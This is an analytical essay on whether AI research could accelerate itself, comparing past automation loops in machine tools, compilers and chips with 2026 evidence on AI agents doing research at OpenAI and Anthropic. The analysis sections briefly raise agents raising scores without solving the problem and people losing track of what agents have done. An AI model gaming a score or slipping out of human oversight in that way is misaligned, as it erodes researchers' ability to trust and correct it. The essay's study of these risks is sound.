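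Yudkowsky had already suggested a way to test how strong the loop at Intel was. In his 2008 post *Sustained Strong Recursion*, he asked what would happen if Intel's engineers could use only computers from 1998, or if somebody gave them sealed computers from 2018. He assumed a doubling time of 18 months and guessed that it would become something like 19 months with the older computers or 17 with the newer ones. He had never worked at Intel and invited correction from anyone who had.

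In the comments on *Sustained Strong Recursion*, a former Intel employee estimated that computers from ten years in the future would make a round of chip design hundreds of times faster. Design time had stayed about the same only because chips had become hundreds of times more complex. But the manufacturing process limits how many transistors fit on a chip, and engineers need physical experiments to improve it. To be cautious, the commenter assumed that better computers would not speed up this process improvement at all. Yudkowsky admitted he had not known how much Intel relied on physical simulation.

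His guess about the doubling time may still have been roughly right, though his reason was wrong. He thought computing power mattered little to Intel's engineers, but it seems to have mattered enormously for design. Intel still couldn't make the chips until the manufacturing process improved.

### Engineers who run on their own chips

Intel's engineers use computers, but they don't run on them. Yudkowsky imagined engineers who were themselves software, running on the chips they designed, so that a faster chip would make them think faster. Let y be the amount of time the engineers have experienced, and suppose that chip speed grows as e^y. For human engineers, y increases at the same rate as ordinary time t, and chip speed grows exponentially. For engineers who run on the chips, y increases at the speed of the chips, so

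dy/dt = e^y, which gives y = −ln(C − t)

C is a constant that depends on the starting point, and y goes to infinity as t approaches C. This is a continuous version of the "speed explosion" that Chalmers described.

Yudkowsky argued in 2013 that growing difficulty was unlikely to cancel this effect, because human engineers could not have kept up exponential progress if chips had been getting harder to improve that quickly. His argument survives Bloom and colleagues' finding that engineers kept it up only with a growing research effort. If each doubling takes 14% more work and the engineers work twice as fast after each one, every doubling takes 57% as long as the last. The doublings would take 24 months, then about 14, then 8, and the whole series would add up to 4.7 years, instead of 4 if difficulty stayed constant. To prevent any acceleration, each doubling would have had to take twice as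 much work as the one before. Research effort would then have had to rise about three-million-fold between 1971 and 2014, far more than it did.

The calculation assumes that twice as many transistors make an engineer think twice as fast. Processors have hardly become faster at running a single chain of steps since 2004, and chipmakers have used the extra transistors to do more things at once. More transistors would therefore provide more engineers, who might duplicate each other's work, rather than faster ones. The calculation also assumes that everything besides the engineers' thinking speeds up, including the months that each wafer spends in the factory.

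Yudkowsky points out that faster physicists would not speed up a particle accelerator, and faster astronomers would still have to wait for telescopes. He suggests checking whether a laboratory closes at night. If it does, its researchers' thinking probably limits its progress more than its instruments do, and he thinks this is true of most research. Chip factories run day and night, which suggests that their equipment is the limit.

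By 2013 he no longer expected Moore's law to play much part in an intelligence explosion. He thought an AI system would get better returns from improving its algorithms or spreading to more existing computers than from waiting for a new generation of chips.

The present dispute is therefore mostly about software. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* says the main question is whether doubling the research effort on AI algorithms, with the number of chips held constant, would at least double their quality. If so, each doubling of AI systems doing research could produce the next. Chipmaking far exceeded that threshold, with about five doublings of transistors for each doubling of research effort, but it did not accelerate because the extra transistors did not become extra engineers. Better AI, by contrast, could add to the research effort if AI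 systems do the research. Nobody can infer the returns on algorithms from the returns on chips, though, and Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* notes that sceptics expect developing and making hardware to hold back progress anyway.

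## What do the steps that resisted automation have in common?

In each of these loops, machines took over some steps while people kept doing others, which helps explain why better tools did not make the whole loop accelerate. The dates below mark early working examples, not general use.

| Step | Machine tools | Compilers | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a goal | Human | Human | Human |
| Propose a change | Human | Partly automated (AI agents, 2026) | Partly automated (layout, 1970s; circuit code, 2025) |
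| Make the new version | Partly automated (computer-controlled cutting, 1952; unattended nights, 1980) | Automated (about 1958) | Partly automated (one-day wafer line, 1974) |
| Judge it | Partly automated (measuring machines) | Partly automated (test suites, comparing builds) | Partly automated (circuit simulation, 1973) |
| Supply materials and energy | Partly automated (robot loading) | Human, but very little work | Partly automated |
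| Repair what breaks | Human | Partly automated (AI agents, 2026) | Mostly human |

Machines do an entire step in only one of the eighteen cells, the translation of a compiler. There are at least five possible reasons why people remained involved in the others: nobody had a mechanical way to judge the result, the skill was tacit, the faults were too rare and varied, somebody had to choose the goal, or somebody had to answer for the result.

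### Missing judges

A machine can search through thousands of changes only if it has a quick way to find out which are better. Programs were placing gates on chips by the 1970s, and they could compare layouts by calculating the length of the wires, which is easy to do. EURISKO was much better at designing fleets of spaceships, which it could test in simulated battles, than at devising new heuristics, for which it had no comparable test. FANUC can run machine tools for a month without staff but still finds visual inspection hard to automate.

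However, to automate a step, a machine needs a way to come up with promising changes as well as a way to judge them. Some steps had a good test long before a machine could do them. Machinists in the 1840s could use dye to see the high spots on a plate, yet workers still scrape some machines by hand. Chip engineers had software to measure a circuit's size and speed for more than thirty years before language models could rewrite the circuit's code well enough to improve it.

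### Skill that nobody could write down

The chemist Michael Polanyi introduced the idea of tacit knowledge, and the sociologist Harry Collins found a good example of it among physicists. In *The TEA Set* (1974), Collins studied laboratories trying to build a new gas laser, which a Canadian defence laboratory had announced in 1970. The builders had to pass an even electrical discharge through gas at atmospheric pressure without causing a spark. Nobody Collins spoke to had managed this from written sources alone, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned one with a working laser, or had exchanged staff with it. Advice from people who had all the details but had never built the laser didn't work. One group made what looked like an exact copy of a working laser, couldn't find out why it failed, and gave up.

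The inventors could not have written down everything that mattered because they didn't know all of it. One scientist had four contradictory theories of how the laser worked.

Some of the difficulty was just secrecy, though. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that a published article never contains enough for anyone else to do the work. Some of the skill was also unnecessary. One laboratory, which had equations for the shape of the electrodes, thought they had to be extremely accurate and couldn't make them. Another filed them roughly to shape from templates, and a third used lengths of aluminium banister rail. Both lasers worked, and two Canadian firms were soon manufacturing the device.

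Tacit knowledge makes a skill hard to write down, but machine builders can often avoid needing the skill. Maudslay put the tool on straight guides instead of working out how a good turner steadies it by hand. This approach works less well when every piece of metal is different, which is why castings have been difficult.

### Rare and varied faults

Machines tend to take over the regular cases first. In machining cells, people still had to clear tangled metal shavings and deal with dirty parts, and in semiconductor factories they look for the causes of defects that nobody has seen before. A machine's success rate on routine cases can hide how much work is left. *The Last Human Gate* (2026), a paper on automating reviews inside organizations, points out that the remaining cases may take more work than average. Suppose a factory has 100 faults a week. A technician can fix 95 of them in ten minutes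 each, and the other five take four hours each. A machine that handles the 95 easy faults saves only 44% of the technician's repair time.

But engineers can also reduce the variety that machines have to handle. FANUC changed the layout of its sheet-metal factory and removed troublesome cables. Yaskawa's robots dealt with most failed screws by trying again, without finding out what had gone wrong. Machines can fix some unfamiliar faults too. Carlini's agents repaired bugs in a new compiler, although they needed GCC as a reference.

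Of the five explanations, this one best fits the repair row of the table. It doesn't explain why people still choose the goals.

### Goals and responsibility

Many scientific calculations use matrices, which are tables of numbers. Computers can invert a matrix extremely fast, but people still have to decide which one to invert and which hypothesis to test, as the economist Charles Jones notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026). Some choices of this kind, such as how much slower a compiler should run in return for producing faster programs, have no correct answer.

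Still, machines have taken over many decisions that used to be part of choosing what to build. Compilers decide which values to keep in a processor's registers, and Design Conductor designed a circuit's architecture from about a page of instructions. People still choose the broad goals, but this takes little time, so it can't explain why hundreds of people spend years on a leading chip. People also had little reason to hand these goals over, since they were building the machines for their own purposes. The top row of the table is therefore weak evidence that machines couldn't choose goals.

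Responsibility is another reason to keep a person involved, especially before a company spends $30 million on masks. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge expected people to remain in automated systems partly because the public would not accept high-risk systems without them (*Ironies of Automation*, 1983). But responsibility can also be a reason to keep people out of a step. Framatome, for example, keeps people out of the translation of its nuclear safety diagrams into code, though somebody at the company is still answerable for the system.

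### Impossible, uneconomic or late?

In the early 1950s, almost all programmers wrote in machine code or assembly language. John Backus, who led IBM's FORTRAN project, recalls in *The History of FORTRAN I, II, and III* (1981) that they were convinced nobody could automate efficient programming. Backus (1976) compares many of them to a priesthood guarding mysteries too complex for ordinary people.

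They had some evidence for this belief, because existing automatic systems made computers run five to ten times slower. Much of the running time went on arithmetic with fractions, which early computers could do only through slow routines, so any other waste was hard to notice. The new IBM 704 had circuits for this arithmetic and did it about ten times as fast, which made other waste obvious. Backus and his team feared that programmers would reject FORTRAN if its programs ran only half as fast as handwritten ones.

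Computing centres also had a strong financial reason to try to automate programming. Programmers cost them at least as much as the computer did, and debugging used a quarter to a half of the computer's time, so programming and debugging could make up three-quarters of the total cost.

IBM shipped the FORTRAN compiler in April 1957. By the autumn of 1958, it was producing more than half the instructions for the roughly 66 IBM 704s in use. It sometimes rearranged calculations in ways that astonished its developers, who said that they, as programmers, would not have thought of them.

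Cutting screws took skilled hands before Maudslay's lathe, and so did drawing chip layouts before placement software. In both cases, people relied on skill because they had no other way to do the work, and the machine or software then did it differently. A step that takes an expert years to learn may therefore still be possible to automate.

Most of the steps in the table that resisted automation seem to have been either automated late or not worth the expense. Writing instructions, placing gates and rewriting circuit code were automated late. The labourer who turned Maudslay's capstan was probably cheap to employ, and Bainbridge notes that the value of a product may not justify automating every part of a process. None of the human steps is known to be impossible for a machine. But the record is biased, because one successful machine proves that a step can be automated, while no number of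 failures proves that it can't. If some of the remaining steps are impossible to automate, they would be hard to distinguish today from those that machines will take over in ten years.

### Why people move up a level

An early FORTRAN user's experience shows how automation changes the work left to people. *The FORTRAN Automatic Coding System* (Backus et al., 1957) reports that he spent four hours writing 47 statements, which the computer turned into about 1,000 instructions in six minutes. The results were wrong, so he traced the mistake to one of his own statements, rewrote it and recompiled the program. He estimated that writing the instructions by hand might have taken three days, plus debugging time.

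To automate a step, engineers have to decide what input the machine will start from, and someone then has to write that input and correct it when the result is wrong. Machinists' decisions moved into the programs that controlled their machines, and chip designers went from drawing transistors to describing what a circuit should do. Cheaper work also encouraged people to attempt bigger projects, so there was plenty of this new work to do.

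The new level may not be much higher than the old one. Backus later complained that languages like FORTRAN still forced programmers to think about the computer's memory one word at a time. The new level may also need fewer people. Once a machine can start from a page of ordinary English, most of the work left for people is deciding what to ask for and judging whether the result is any good.

### The value of the last human step

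The economist Michael Kremer offered a simple model of why the remaining steps can become more valuable. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, took the name from the seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In his model, each step has a quality q, the share of the product's full value that survives that step on average. Leaving out machinery and the scale of production,

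value = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

If a project has ten steps and people do each one at a quality of 0.95, the product keeps 0.95¹⁰, or 60%, of its full value. If machines take over nine of the steps and do them at 0.999, the product keeps 94%.

If the person doing the tenth step improves from 0.95 to 0.99, the product's value rises by 4 percentage points when machines do the other nine steps, compared with 2.5 before automation. Good work on the tenth step is worth more because mistakes elsewhere are less likely to ruin it. If the machines were worse than the people they replaced, with a quality of 0.90, the same improvement would add only 1.5 points.

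Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, add that people can spend the time automation saves them on the steps they still do. They call this the "focus" mechanism. In the example, the person might reach 0.99 because they now have all day for a step that used to get an hour, and the product would then keep 98% of its value. Workers' income can therefore rise under partial automation.

A step that still needs people may need fewer of them. A lawyer who no longer reviews routine documents can think harder about strategy, but if clients don't want more legal work, firms will need fewer lawyers (Gans, in *The Last Ten Per Cent*). Chip engineers kept their jobs partly because customers wanted much larger chips.

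Kremer also considers steps done in sequence, where a mistake near the end wastes all the earlier work, so the most reliable workers should come last. For example, Rembrandt's assistants prepared the canvas and painted most of a figure, and he painted the face and hands. This is a good argument for having an expert check a chip design before anyone pays for the masks, as long as the expert makes fewer mistakes than the available machines. Once a machine makes fewer mistakes than the expert, it should do the final check by the same argument.

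Other economists describe the remaining steps as weak links. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, use a model in which a large amount of one task can't make up for a shortage of another. With two equally important tasks, one version of their formula gives

1 / output = 1 / task 1 + 1 / task 2

If people do 10 units of each task, output is 5. If a machine raises the first task to 1,000 units, output rises to 9.9, and no further increase in that task can raise it above 10. Amdahl's law uses the same arithmetic. Moving people from the first task to the second raises the limit, but they can move only once.

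In the same model, Jones and Tonetti estimate that US businesses would have lost 87% of their productivity growth between 1950 and 2023 if they had kept improving their machines but automated no new tasks. To make the estimate, they asked ChatGPT which tasks were automated in which year, a measurement they call "heroic", so the exact figure deserves little weight. In their simulations of the future, growth becomes explosive only after machines take over the last weak links.

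As the last human step becomes more valuable, a company can gain more by automating it, and may do so even before a machine is as good as a person. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and Immorlica, 2026) shows that a company can reduce its costs by giving AI a step that people do better, if the steps next to it are already automated. One possible reason is the cost of handing work over. Suppose a person does a step for $10 and AI does it for $15, including the cost of its extra mistakes. If passing the work to the person and back costs $4 each way, using the person costs $18, so AI is cheaper. Demirer and colleagues also found that, in practice, AI is more likely to do a step when it does the neighbouring ones.

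### Practice that automation takes away

Bainbridge wrote mainly about people who operate industrial plants. A designer who thinks operators are unreliable tries to eliminate them, but still leaves them the tasks he can't work out how to automate. The operators usually have to watch the automatic controls and take over if something goes wrong.

Taking over from automatic controls requires practice. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new level smoothly with a few adjustments, while an inexperienced one keeps overshooting. An expert who has spent years watching the controls may have lost this skill. He also has to take over when the plant is behaving strangely, which calls for more skill than normal operation, and he starts without a feel for what the process is doing. Operators who controlled plants by hand used to arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get that feel.

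Watching an automated system is difficult too. Even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens on it. Automatic controls can also hide a fault by compensating for it until it is too large to correct. And if a company installed a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator has no good way to know which of its decisions to overrule.

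Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for a short time each shift, or having them practise on simulators. But nobody can simulate a fault they don't know about, so she also wanted operators to learn general problem-solving strategies. The most reliable plants might need to spend the most on training, because their operators get the least practice at work.

Her argument applies less strongly to compilers and chip design, where people usually have time to think. She noted that people are impressive problem solvers when they aren't under time pressure. An engineer can spend a week on a failed simulation, while a plant operator may have only minutes. But more time doesn't restore a skill that people have stopped using. GCC's developers, who never needed to build their compiler from a small seed, didn't notice when their changes made such a build much harder.

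## Which steps of AI research do people still do?

Suppose researchers at an AI company want their next model to make fewer mistakes in long calculations. They first decide that the problem is worth a month of somebody's time and the use of some of the company's processors. They design an approach, such as training the model on solutions in which it catches its own errors, and build the data and code for it. They run a small training run and a test, then analyse the scores to see whether the method helped or any improvement was due to chance. Finally, they tell the people who train the company's main model, who may adopt the method.

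These six phases come from *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (June 2026), by the research group Epoch AI. The paper splits the phases into more than sixty tasks and rates each from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the task with little or no human involvement. The ratings are subjective, and Epoch AI warns that a list of the tasks people do now could miss progress by AI systems that work quite differently. Such systems might never need to write a memo, for instance, if they could pass on results another way.

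Most of the measurements come from OpenAI and Anthropic, which sell the agents they measure. Scientific American quotes Mark Riedl of the Georgia Institute of Technology, who complained that the big AI companies were "all jumping on the 'recursive self-improvement' hype train". But outsiders can't watch these companies' researchers at work, so there is little other data.

### Counting the agents' work

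OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organization used 3.1 workdays of agent time for every workday of human labour. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* converts this to 24.8 hours of agent time per eight-hour human day, summed across agents running at the same time, including agents that other agents start. The ratio measures only how long the agents ran, so five agents that each spend an hour on the same bug add five hours even if none of them fixes it.

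By October the average had reached 5.7 agent workdays per researcher per day, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). The median researcher's agents would have cost $2,400 a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers.

OpenAI also estimates how often agents finish the tasks that researchers give them. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the results for tasks that agents completed without human help:

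| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

For its September report, OpenAI had an AI classifier estimate how long each task would take a person and decide whether the agent had succeeded. OpenAI left out tasks with an uncertain outcome. It updated its method for the comparison between March and October.

Researchers may also have changed what they delegate. Suppose agents succeed at 60% of the tasks that suit them and 20% of the others. If researchers learn which tasks are suitable and raise their share from 10% to 65%, the overall success rate rises from 24% to 46% without any improvement in the agents. But that would be a big change in habits over seven months, and agents have also improved on tests where the tasks stay the same, so better agents probably explain a good part of the rise.

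In the six months before the September report, people had to step in at least once in over half of the four- to eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully.

Anthropic estimates that its model Claude led 26% of the company's research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Claude counts as leading a task if it completes most of it from a broad request while a person supervises, which is nearly the same as level 4 on Epoch AI's scale. The estimate gives more weight to tasks that take people longer, and Claude produced some of the ratings. People still supervise all of the work in the 26%, and Claude may do large parts of the tasks in the other 74%.

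### Deciding what to work on

OpenAI used Epoch AI's list of types of work to sort the text its agents wrote between January and August. The amount of text grew in every category. Code was the largest category in January. Technical help and monitoring training runs have grown notably since then, but high-level planning is still a minimal share of the text.

Planning's share of the text is weak evidence about who makes the decisions. Dropping a project takes one sentence, while carrying one out takes perhaps thousands of lines of code, so planning would be a small share even if agents did all of it.

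OpenAI and Anthropic both say that people choose the direction of their research. At OpenAI, people set the research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June, reports that Claude is still much worse than people at choosing goals.

Researchers can't easily test this ability, because a laboratory doesn't find out how the projects it turned down would have gone. Anthropic built an easier test, a benchmark called TASTE, in which a model has to pick which of two research proposals experienced AI safety researchers preferred. The benchmark has 92 pairs, and Anthropic estimates that other researchers would agree with its answers 77% of the time. The best model in the original tests, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time at its highest effort setting. Random guessing would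 do at least that well about one time in 25. TASTE measures only whether a model agrees with researchers, who may be wrong about which project is better.

### Designing experiments

Anthropic thinks people still have an advantage in research taste, including knowing when to abandon an approach. *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste* explains that a model with good taste learns more from the same amount of computing because it picks the right experiments. If one researcher's ideas work one time in five and another's one time in twenty, the second needs four times as many experiments for each success.

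AI researchers used to expect that people would keep forming the hypotheses and analysing the results. All those interviewed for *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (2024) expected automation over the next five years to focus on coding and debugging instead.

Anthropic has since compared Claude's decisions with those of its own researchers. It used sessions from early 2026 in which researchers worked with its coding agent on open-ended problems, such as a training run that kept crashing. From these it picked 129 moments when the researcher was about to take a detour that didn't help. Various Claude models saw only the work up to that point and suggested a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, then judged whether the model's next step or the researcher's was better. Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51% of the time, and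 Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

Anthropic chose these moments because the researcher had gone wrong, so Claude's 64% doesn't mean it has better judgment than the researchers. For comparison, the company took 127 moments when the researcher's next move was already strong, and there the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. This suggests that the judge did not simply favour other copies of Claude. It also allows a rough calculation. If a share x of all decisions are like the bad moments and the rest are like the good ones, the model wins overall when

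0.64x + 0.20(1 − x) > 0.5

which requires x to be more than about 68%. Researchers at Anthropic presumably do better than that. The measure is more useful for comparing models with each other, since they all faced the same moments.

Claude has also designed all the experiments in a whole project. In work that Anthropic published in April 2026, a group of Claude agents tackled an open problem in AI safety, which was roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The researchers scored each method between two limits. The lower limit was how well the weak supervisor did by itself, and the upper limit was how well the strong model did after training on correct answers:

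share of the gap closed = (score − lower limit) / (upper limit − lower limit)

The agents closed 97% of the gap between the two limits, while two human researchers closed 23%. If the limits were 60 and 80, those results would be scores of 79.4 and 64.6. The agents proposed hypotheses, tested them and shared their findings with each other.

The two researchers spent about a week on the problem, or perhaps 80 hours between them, while the agents worked for a total of 800 hours, so the comparison doesn't show that an agent is better than a researcher hour for hour. The agents' computing cost about $18,000, or $22.50 an hour, which shows that agents can be cheap. Their result didn't transfer cleanly to the large models that Anthropic offers to customers. People had chosen the problem and written scoring rules that let the agents quickly tell whether an idea had worked, but much of AI research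 has no such score until somebody invents one.

For its November report, OpenAI interviewed its own researchers about where their ideas came from. They criticized AI agents' research judgment and complained about "AI slop". They credited people with the GPT-6 Astra ideas they discussed, but said that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped generate key insights for the first stage of training GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would stay better than agents at coming up with ideas. These interviews depend on researchers' memory of who thought of what, which is hard to work out after a long conversation with an agent, and researchers may prefer to think that the best ideas were theirs.

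Scientists outside the AI companies also tend to bring their own questions. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed more than half a million messages that academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. The scientists often asked ChatGPT to propose a research direction when they were looking for one, but when developing a specific question, they usually supplied it themselves and asked for improvements or criticism.

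### Building the code

Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its main codebase in May 2026. Before February 2025, its share was in the low single digits. Anthropic's leaders have publicly estimated 90% or more, but their figure includes scripts and experimental code. Engineers now mostly tell Claude what to write and review the result.

In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer added eight times as many lines of code a day as in 2024. Anthropic thinks this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

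Many of Anthropic's employees thought Claude's code was worse than people's in late 2025 and roughly as good by the middle of 2026. The company expects it to be better within a year. People can't review code as quickly as Claude writes it, so human review has become a bottleneck. Claude now checks every proposed change as well. Anthropic tested Claude's reviews on the bugs behind past incidents on its website, all of which had got past the existing checks. Claude would have caught about a third of them and missed the rest. The test can't show whether Claude or a person is the better reviewer, because it left out the bugs that the existing checks had caught.

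Agents do best when they can test their own work quickly. Anthropic gives each model it releases some code that trains a small AI system, and asks the model to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing a set of correctness checks. The model rewrites the code, times it and tries again. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

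The speed-up depends heavily on how wasteful the starting code was, so Anthropic warns against reading it as a gain in real training. A threefold speed-up already removes two-thirds of the running time, and a 52-fold one removes 98%. Still, the test is better evidence of progress than the delegated tasks are, because its goal and checks stay the same.

Agents have more trouble with some of the code that a company depends on. Between August and mid-October, OpenAI's agents succeeded without help at only 25% of tasks that involved writing code to run finished models and serve them to users, so people have to help with or redo most of these tasks. The code has to be fast and reliable on large numbers of machines, and an agent may not be able to check that from its own workspace.

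### Running the experiments

Over the same period, OpenAI's agents succeeded without help at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems. An agent can watch a run's steady stream of measurements all night. That still leaves about one task in five for people, and a missed fault in a large run could waste a lot of computing.

Agents also answer many of the questions that researchers used to ask each other when something broke. Several teams at OpenAI held office hours to help researchers with their experiments. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Researchers posted less in one of the main technical support channels, and OpenAI found no sign that they had moved their questions to another channel run by people.

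In the previous section's table, repair was one of the steps that people mostly kept, because faults are rare and varied. Software faults now seem to be an exception. At Anthropic, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computers and a little text about the problem. Claude tested one setting at a time until it found the debugging option that caused the crashes, then reproduced the fault and confirmed a fix. The work took about two hours, and Anthropic estimates that a person would have needed two to three days. In another case, Claude diagnosed and repaired a broken pipeline, tested the repair, and asked an engineer whether to put it into use.

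The company chose to publish these examples, so they show what Claude can do but not how often it does it. They also concern faults that an agent can investigate through software. People still have to replace a failed processor or a damaged cable.

OpenAI's researchers ran more experiments per person in August than in any other month since the company began counting in January 2025. Both their use of agents and the company's computing power had grown, and the count doesn't show how much each contributed.

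### Analysing the results

Somebody has to decide whether an improvement is real before a company builds on it. Agents can now do much of the mechanical checking. CORE-Bench tests whether a model can reproduce a paper's results by running the original code on the original data. Models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and came close to a perfect score fifteen months later. Papers that include their code and data are an easy case, however, and researchers can still misinterpret a reproducible result.

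The companies also use AI to judge AI. Anthropic reports that Claude's success rate on its employees' most open-ended tasks reached 76% in May, up 50 percentage points in six months. Claude itself classifies a session as successful if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing corrections. A session may therefore count as a success even if the agent made a subtle mistake that neither the user nor the judge detected. The 76% can't be compared directly with OpenAI's 46%, which covers different tasks and comes from a different judge.

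A large batch of AI results can take a lot of work to check. On October 6, OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. The next day it withdrew three because of a sign error and revised fourteen others, and it made further corrections later in the month. Mathematicians could check many of those arguments with a proof checker, but experiments in AI research usually have no equivalent. A researcher has to ask whether the test was fair, whether the gain would survive in a larger model, and whether the agent raised the score without solving the problem.

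People can also lose track of what their agents have done. One Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore." Bainbridge made a similar point about plant operators, who find it hard to take over from automatic controls they haven't been following.

### Communicating

The evidence on communication is mostly anecdotal. The agents in Anthropic's supervision project shared findings with each other. When an agent answers a person's technical question, it replaces a conversation between two people. An Anthropic employee wrote that asking Claude is faster and leaves no favour to return, but regretted that each question was "a lost bid for human collaboration", because small favours had made colleagues aware of each other's work.

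People in a company also still decide what to do next by talking to each other. Anthropic says its employees now produce far more ideas, tools and simulations than the company has the capacity to pursue. Agents can summarize them all, but teams still have to persuade each other about which ones belong in the next model.

### How much faster the research goes

In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 employees on its research teams how their output with Mythos Preview compared with what they would produce without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower, partly because developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

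OpenAI asked a question that forces people to give something up. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would have traded 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best coding agents. If a team's output depends only on its people, and agents multiply each person's output by m, then the team can give up this share of its people and produce as much as before:

share given up = 1 − 1/m

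If a team could give up 40% of its people, m would be about 1.7, because six people with agents would match ten without. If agents made everyone four times as productive, the team could give up 75%. The two surveys covered different companies and models, and people may be unwilling to trade away colleagues even hypothetically. Still, the lower figure is probably more accurate, because it is closer to the one outside estimate.

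That estimate comes from METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models. The Rundown AI reports that METR compared Anthropic's models' recent benchmark progress with their earlier progress and found that they were improving 1.9 times as fast (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR thought AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration, but it couldn't run a controlled experiment, and in the published assessment, Anthropic redacted much of the evidence METR found most informative. The benchmarks also consist of clearly defined tasks, so research with vaguer goals may not have sped up as much.

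A company whose engineers each contribute eight times as much code may therefore be improving its models only about twice as fast. Some of the extra code probably has little value, and writing code faster doesn't by itself speed up the rest of the research.

### Who does what in late 2026

| Phase | What agents do | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Decide | Suggest directions when asked | Choose the problems, divide up staff and processors, and drop projects |
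| Design | Plan experiments once they have a question, sometimes with better results than researchers | Set the question and the scoring, and supply many of the main ideas |
| Build | Write most of the code | Explain what the code is for, rescue difficult tasks and review the results |
| Run | Watch training runs and repair many software faults | Handle the faults that agents miss, approve some repairs and look after the hardware |
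| Analyse | Rerun experiments, look for bugs and score routine work | Decide which results to trust and what they mean |
| Communicate | Answer technical questions and share findings with other agents | Agree on which results go into the next model |

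## Is AI research like the earlier loops?

As in the older loops, people's work in AI research has moved to whichever step is slowest. Anthropic sees Amdahl's law in its own work, where human review delays code.

Like chipmaking, AI research depends on inputs it doesn't produce. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) estimates that each year a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing, spending on hardware grows 2.5-fold, and better algorithms get the same result from a third of the computing. Together, these gains are equivalent to about 11 times as much computing each year. If companies could get no more chips and no better ones, only the threefold gain from algorithms would remain. A sceptic could therefore expect AI research to repeat the history of chips, with fast progress that never accelerates because each step takes more people, processors and electricity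 than the last.

One good argument that AI research differs from the older loops is that AI systems now do some of the thinking, so a better tool can also mean better ideas. Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that the older loops were weak because people did the thinking in all of them. A better lathe, for example, didn't make Maudslay any cleverer. AI systems can also try out many of their ideas quickly. An agent can rewrite a small program and time it within minutes, while a wafer spends months in the factory and a new kind of scanner takes years to develop.

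### Three loops at three speeds

Both sides may be right about different parts of AI development. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) divides AI development into three loops. For each one, the table adds the closest earlier loop.

| Loop | What AI systems would do | Main delay | Closest earlier loop | Chance of accelerating by itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Improve training methods, data and other software | About 3 months to train a new model | Compilers | 50% |
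| Chip technology | Do the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML | Many months to change the factories and make new chips | Chip design and mask correction | 65% |
| Chip production | Build and run chip factories with robots | Years to build a factory | Machine tools | 80% |

Forethought calls its percentages very rough, and they apply only if AI has fully automated the loop and neither regulation nor conflict interferes.

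An improvement in AI software is like a new compiler in that a company can copy the file at almost no cost. Unlike a compiler, an AI system can also propose new methods. The chip production loop would have to make its own machinery, like the lunar factory that participants in a NASA study sketched in 1980. As with that factory, anything the loop couldn't make would limit its growth.

Robots building robots is the slowest loop, but it has the best chance of accelerating. Twice as many robots can build about twice as many robots and factories, as long as the materials hold out, and better robots would speed this up further. Research is not guaranteed to scale this way, because ideas get harder to find. Progress in AI software accelerates only if each doubling of research effort more than doubles the software's efficiency. Forethought estimates that each doubling of effort yields 1.2 doublings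 of efficiency, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6.

Forethought expects AI to automate software research first. AI companies can record their own researchers at work, while chip specialists work elsewhere and often pass on their knowledge through apprenticeships. New hardware also needs physical testing. But the software and hardware loops already overlap, because AI systems were improving circuits by 2025.

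### A search with a score

One of those systems was AlphaEvolve, a coding agent that runs on Google's Gemini models. A user gives it a description of the problem, a simple program that solves it badly, and an evaluator, which is code that scores proposed solutions. The models rewrite some of the better programs found so far, and the evaluator runs and scores the new versions. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares this to natural selection, with the models as the source of variation and the evaluator as the test of fitness.

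Google used AlphaEvolve to speed up a routine that multiplies large tables of numbers while a Gemini model trains. The routine splits each multiplication into smaller blocks, and the best way to split it depends on the processor. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that the new version ran 23% faster and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. These figures imply that the routine took up about 5% of training time, so no speedup to it could have saved more than that. AlphaEvolve also replaced weeks of expert work with days of automated experiments.

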